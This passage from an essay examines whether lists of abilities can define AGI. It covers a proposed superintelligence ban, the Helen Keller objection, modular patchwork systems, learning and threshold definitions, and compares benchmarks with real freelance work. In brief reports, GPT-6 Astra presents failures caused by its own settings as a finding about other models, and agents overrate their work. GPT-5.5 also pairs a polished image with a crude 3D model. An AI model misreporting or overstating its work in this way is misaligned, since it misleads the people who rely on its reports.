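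Waser disagreed with Wang that the kinds of definition should be kept apart. He compared keeping them apart to the story of the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and mistake it for the whole. He recommended keeping one definition while taking ideas from the others. For AGI lists, this would mean using a principle to decide what belongs on the list and using the list to decide what to test. Laird and Wray came closest to this because they derived their items from an explicit account of the world an agent has to deal with.

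On this evidence, some items are less arbitrary than others. An agent that has to cope with new tasks for years needs to learn, whether one starts from its environment, from a job such as air traffic control or from Wang's principle. These arguments don't depend on how people happen to be built, so they are better support for including learning than its presence on all seven lists. Emotion and musical communication have no comparable support. The boundaries between items are the most arbitrary part. Planning is a separate area on the workshop's list, one point out of a hundred on the 2025 list and part of the executive functions on the 2026 list. None of the five methods shows which arrangement is right for a machine.

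### When a list becomes law

An arbitrary line can have serious consequences when it is part of a law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, targets superintelligence, not AGI. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, said "match or exceed", which would have covered many systems that researchers would call AGI. The bill also lists "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*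 (2026), an article opposing the bill, counts six and reports that nobody could develop, own, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the capacity to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Because any one trait is enough, each trait added to the list bans more systems, whereas each ability added to a definition of AGI that requires all of them excludes more systems. On a literal reading, a poker program that bluffs has the capacity to deceive humans. The sponsors said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories already develop. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, so developers would need to know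 how much faster research has to go before a system "greatly" accelerates it.

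## Whether any list can be complete

Even if every item on a list is well justified, the list may still leave something out. Critics who object that no list is complete can have any of three kinds of completeness in mind:

- *Human coverage.* The list includes every ability that people have.
- *Joint sufficiency.* Any system with all the listed abilities is generally intelligent.
- *Reach beyond known tasks.* Any system with all the listed abilities can also cope with tasks that nobody had thought of when the authors wrote the list.

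A list of abilities might be sufficient for general intelligence without covering everything people can do. It might omit smell, for example. A list that does cover everything can become incomplete as people start doing new things. A complete list from 1900 would not have included debugging a computer program.

How much of human ability a list covers depends mostly on how broad its items are. The single item "thinking" covers every mental ability but is useless to a tester. Narrower items are more informative, but an author could keep adding them forever. For example, a list that includes recognising faces could also include recognising faces in old photographs.

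It is also unclear whose abilities a list should cover. People differ widely in culture, education and access to tools, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison which cannot serve as a theoretical definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) denies that human cognition is general "in any meaningful way". On that view, even a complete list of human abilities would describe a specialised system. People do lack some abilities that machines already have. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* gives the example of perceiving with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. But people also learn things that evolution cannot have prepared them for, as Newell pointed out, so their cognition is general in at least that way.

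### Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking

In 2002 Voss argued that his prototype could manage with very limited senses and movement, because deaf, blind and severely paralysed people can be highly intelligent. He concluded that rich senses and free movement are not essential to developing AGI. His examples were Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later earned a college degree and wrote several books, and Stephen Hawking, who did much of his work in physics while almost completely paralysed.

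If Keller was generally intelligent and could neither see nor hear, she is a counterexample to any strict definition that requires sight or hearing.

The argument counts most directly against *A Definition of AGI*, which gives ten points each to visual and auditory processing and six to visual and auditory working memory. Keller could have scored at most 74 out of 100. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted to avoid relying on tasks that a system might solve "through compensatory strategies". Keller's education depended on such strategies. Her teacher spelled words into her hand, and she read raised print with her fingers.

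Stephen Hawking would have failed almost everything under physical action in the workshop's 2012 list, though the list was never meant as a strict definition. Google DeepMind's profiles compare systems with the human median, and Helen Keller would probably have fallen below it in perception. Google DeepMind acknowledges in a footnote that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. But Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

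Keller had touch, smell and taste, and Hawking could see, hear and operate a computer with small movements, so neither case shows that a mind can do without any input or output. Both cases fit Voss's own list, which requires some senses and some means of action but no particular ones. Hawking's case also doesn't show that a mind could develop without free movement, since he was about 21 when doctors diagnosed his illness. A better example is the Irish writer Christy Brown, who was born with cerebral palsy and had good control of only his left foot.

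Defenders of the lists can reply that a standard for machines does not have to fit every person. Airlines require pilots to see well without implying anything about the intelligence of blind people, and a buyer may reasonably want an AGI that can see. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their target as capabilities that well-educated people frequently have, which allows for people who lack some of them.

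This is a good defence of a specification, but it means dropping the claim that the items are necessary for general intelligence. A machine with exactly Keller's abilities would be artificial and as generally intelligent as she was, but it would not qualify as an artificial general intelligence under the 2025 definition.

### A system that passes every item

Removing unnecessary items from a list does not make the remaining ones sufficient. A good test of sufficiency is the bundle of special-purpose programs that worried earlier researchers. For this test, the bundle would have one module for each item on the list, and the modules could not exchange results.

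This system could earn full marks on every item and still fail at a problem that a child could solve. For example, an architect might show it a floor plan and ask whether the new bathroom will suit a client who mentioned last week that her wheelchair is 70 centimetres wide. The vision module can read on the plan that the door is 65 centimetres wide, the memory module has stored the width of the wheelchair, and the mathematics module can work out that 70 is more than 65. But no module has both widths, so the system does not detect that the client will be unable to get into her bathroom.

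In 2009, Laird and colleagues described it as widely accepted that a human-level system must integrate many capabilities, with "non-trivial interactions" between them. Such a system can still have separate parts. Burnell and colleagues point out that the human brain also has modules, but they are interconnected.

A patchwork would be harder to build than it sounds, because many tests already require several abilities. Answering questions about a story from two days ago takes language as well as memory, so the engineer would have to build some language ability into the memory module. Still, the engineer would only have to handle the combinations that appear in the tests.

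One way to repair the list is to test more combinations of abilities. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure how well a system integrates every combination of senses. With sight, hearing and text, there are only four combinations (three pairs and one set of three). With ten abilities, there are 1,013 combinations of two or more (2¹⁰ − 10 − 1), and each can occur in countless tasks. Testing the two composite faculties on Google DeepMind's list, problem solving and social cognition, covers some of these combinations but cannot cover them all.

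The other way is to require that a system can combine any of its abilities whenever a task needs it. This excludes the patchwork entirely. But the requirement covers every other ability on the list and every possible task, so it comes close to restating the word "general", and testers can still check only a sample of the combinations and tasks.

Tests of integration are also poor at diagnosing failures, which is what lists do best. Laird and colleagues warned that when many capabilities interact, it is often hard to tell which part of a system is responsible for its behaviour. A system that overlooks the wheelchair may have misread the plan, forgotten the client's remark or failed to connect the two.

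### The dilemma over learning

A well-integrated system might still be limited to the abilities on its list. Laird and colleagues used "taskability" for how well a system can understand and start on a new task. People can do this without help from a programmer who knows how their minds represent things, but most systems in 2009 could pursue only the tasks programmers had given them.

A list cannot include every future task, but it can include the ability to learn new ones. If it includes the ability to learn any new ability, its other items look redundant, because a system that lacked one of them could learn it. If it does not, a system could have every listed ability and still be unable to handle a new task.

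Each half of the dilemma has support in published work. Voss wrote that a crucial measure of general intelligence is a system's ability to acquire knowledge and skills, "not how much it possesses". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* similarly criticises existing definitions for emphasising ability over adaptability. Laird and colleagues' remarks about new tasks support the other half, as does Burnell and colleagues' certainty that AI systems will develop capabilities that do not fit their ten faculties. None of these authors states the dilemma in this form. Both the dilemma and the replies to it below are inferences from their positions.

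*A Definition of AGI* could be criticized for leaving out novelty. It gives one point for adaptation and ten for storing new memories, but tests these with tasks such as discovering a sorting rule or remembering a cipher, so a system could score 100 without being able to learn bookkeeping. Google DeepMind's list could more easily be criticized for redundancy. Its learning faculty covers six kinds of learning, including learning from consequences, from watching others and from practice. A system that excelled at all six could presumably acquire much of the legal, medical and financial knowledge that the list includes separately under memory.

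Learning differs from the other items on the list because it describes what a system may be able to do later, while the others could describe what it can do now. A gifted six-year-old may be able to learn calculus but cannot yet help anyone with it. An employer cares about that difference, but in Voss's view the child's general intelligence lies in the ability to learn, and knowing calculus is one result of it.

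A better reply is that the other items specify what such learning needs. A system that can learn any trade must be able to take in information, keep it, try things out and notice its mistakes, but listing these requirements would still help an engineer find out why a system was failing to learn. Voss's five foundational abilities were a list of this kind, although nobody has shown that they are enough.

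This reply only protects items that learning depends on. Long-term memory clearly qualifies, but knowing the aims of the Congress of Vienna, one of the sample questions in *A Definition of AGI*, does not. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics account for 30 of that list's 100 points, and most of what they test is the result of learning. (Reading is an enormous help to a student, but people learned for thousands of years without it.)

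Requiring the ability to learn *anything* is also too strict, since even people cannot do it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* offers a more realistic measure, the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks. But the result depends on the choice of tasks. Suppose system A learns a new board game in one hour and a new language in 100, while system B takes 10 hours for a game and 20 for a language. If half the test tasks are games and half are languages, B is faster, averaging 15 hours per task to A's 50.5. If 99% of them are games, A is faster, averaging about 2 hours to B's 10. According to *The Relativity of AGI*, no standard distribution of tasks exists to settle such cases. A definition based on learning therefore has the same problem as Wang's principle, because someone still has to choose the tasks.

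Testers can go somewhat beyond known tasks by inventing new ones after the developers have finished the system. This is a rule about how to run the tests, and rewording the items on the list can't replace it.

### Do list scores predict real work?

An incomplete list could still be useful if its scores predicted what a system can do in practice, but the abilities of current AI systems are so uneven that this is doubtful. AI systems proved major open theorems in 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new models also formalised the famously difficult proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer could check every step. Yet Fable 5.2 matched professional work on fewer than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

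Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety developed this index with Scale Labs from real paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent succeeds on a project if human judges find its work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. According to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index first appeared, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent less than a year later. The table compares newer results, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, with results on three other tests. All figures are percentages.

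| Model | Using a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | Reading charts (Chartography) | Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 41.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 21.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5 | 57.2 | 71.0 | 20.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5 | 65.6 | 44.8 | 17.9 |

Fable 5.2 leads in every column, but otherwise the tests are a poor guide to the freelance results. Opus 5.5 is only about two points behind Fable 5.2 at using a computer, yet it succeeds on about half as many freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra comes last at using a computer and answering expert questions but does better than Fable 5.1 on the projects. Fable 5.1's weakness at reading charts might explain why it does worse. But Anthropic reports more than a dozen tests, and with only four models, some tests would roughly match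 the freelance ranking by chance.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks from their own workplace, the research organisation Epoch AI. The two best models met an average of 65 per cent of the criteria for human employees, but all of the work would still have had to be revised or rejected. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying such short outputs that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, and found that none met the employee standard.

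A total score can also hide differences that matter for a particular job. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

There is hardly any evidence for the ability lists themselves. A reader who commented on Hong and colleagues' article pointed out that GPT-5 had completed only 1.7 per cent of the freelance projects despite scoring 57 or 58 on the 2025 list. But only GPT-4 and GPT-5 have published scores on that list, and two systems are too few to establish a relationship between scores and project completion. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that their definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and that the score does not directly predict automation.

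Even a score that ranks systems correctly can be misleading about how good they are. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, which ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human judges did. But it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 per cent for the human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and unfinished, which a judge could discover only by opening the model.

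These results only weakly support Google DeepMind's hypothesis that a system with a significant weakness in any faculty will be unable to do some things most people can. Most people cannot design a ring in 3D or animate an advertisement either, so a system that fails at such projects may still do everything most people can. The researchers also did not measure the agents' faculties separately.

On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. They finished hours' worth of coding in minutes but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. These results fit poorly with Burnell and colleagues' expectation that a system that cannot plan will struggle with long tasks. They do not refute it, because a long project may need little planning, but they suggest that the length of a job is a poor guide to the faculties it requires.

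Better support comes from a change the Center for AI Safety made to its agents. The agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work, so the Center added a second agent that reviewed each piece and sent it back for revision. The results improved, which suggests that poor self-monitoring had caused some of the failures, as the hypothesis would predict for a weakness in metacognition. But the Center does not say how much the results improved, and a second opinion also helps people who monitor themselves well.

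### At least eight of ten

Many ordinary concepts have no strict definition. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the example of "game". Chess, football and patience may share no feature that makes them all games, but they resemble one another in overlapping ways. General intelligence might be a similar cluster concept, which would mean that a system needs enough of the listed abilities but no particular one. A definition can make "enough" precise by setting a threshold, such as at least eight of ten abilities.

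If a system either has or lacks each ability, 56 different profiles meet this requirement:

- 45 profiles lack exactly two abilities (10 × 9 ÷ 2).
- 10 profiles lack exactly one.
- 1 profile lacks none.

A machine that, like Keller, lacked only sight and hearing would pass, as it should. But a machine that lacked only reasoning and long-term memory would also pass, and it is hard to accept that such a machine would be generally intelligent. An author could require those two abilities and at least six of the other eight, which would leave 37 passing profiles (28 + 8 + 1). But the two required abilities would then be necessary conditions, so the author would again have to show that no generally intelligent system could lack either of them.

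The rule also needs a second threshold, for the score at which a system counts as having an ability. On the 2025 list, GPT-5 scored at least four points out of ten in exactly eight domains, so it would count as an AGI with a pass mark of four, despite its zero for memory storage. If the pass mark were five, it would pass in only five domains.

Some people set a threshold for tasks instead of abilities. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that an AGI should manage "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", and objects that this seems to exclude physical tasks such as walking. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks for an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this leaves out most jobs, in which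 using a computer is only one task among many.

Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and thought the website it built would have taken people months. But the first version was accurate but joyless, and the model did not identify this problem until he complained. His verdict also depends on how one counts tasks, since programming could be one task or thousands. Laird and colleagues noted in 2009 that researchers had no measure of how diverse a set of tasks is.

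Thresholds deal with the objection from Keller and Hawking, because a system can lack an ability or two and still qualify. They do not exclude the patchwork, because any system with all ten abilities also has at least eight. Lowering the requirement can only admit more systems. For the same reason, a threshold cannot make up for a list that leaves out learning.

A threshold also turns the definition into a decision about when to start using the term. If someone requires eight abilities out of ten, no discovery about minds would show that the number should have been seven. A strict list, by contrast, is meant to state what general intelligence consists of, so a counterexample can prove it wrong.

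A cluster concept at least rests on an empirical claim, that the listed abilities usually occur together. This is roughly true of people, so an adult with eight of the ten abilities probably has the other two. It is much less safe to assume this of machines, since GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories.
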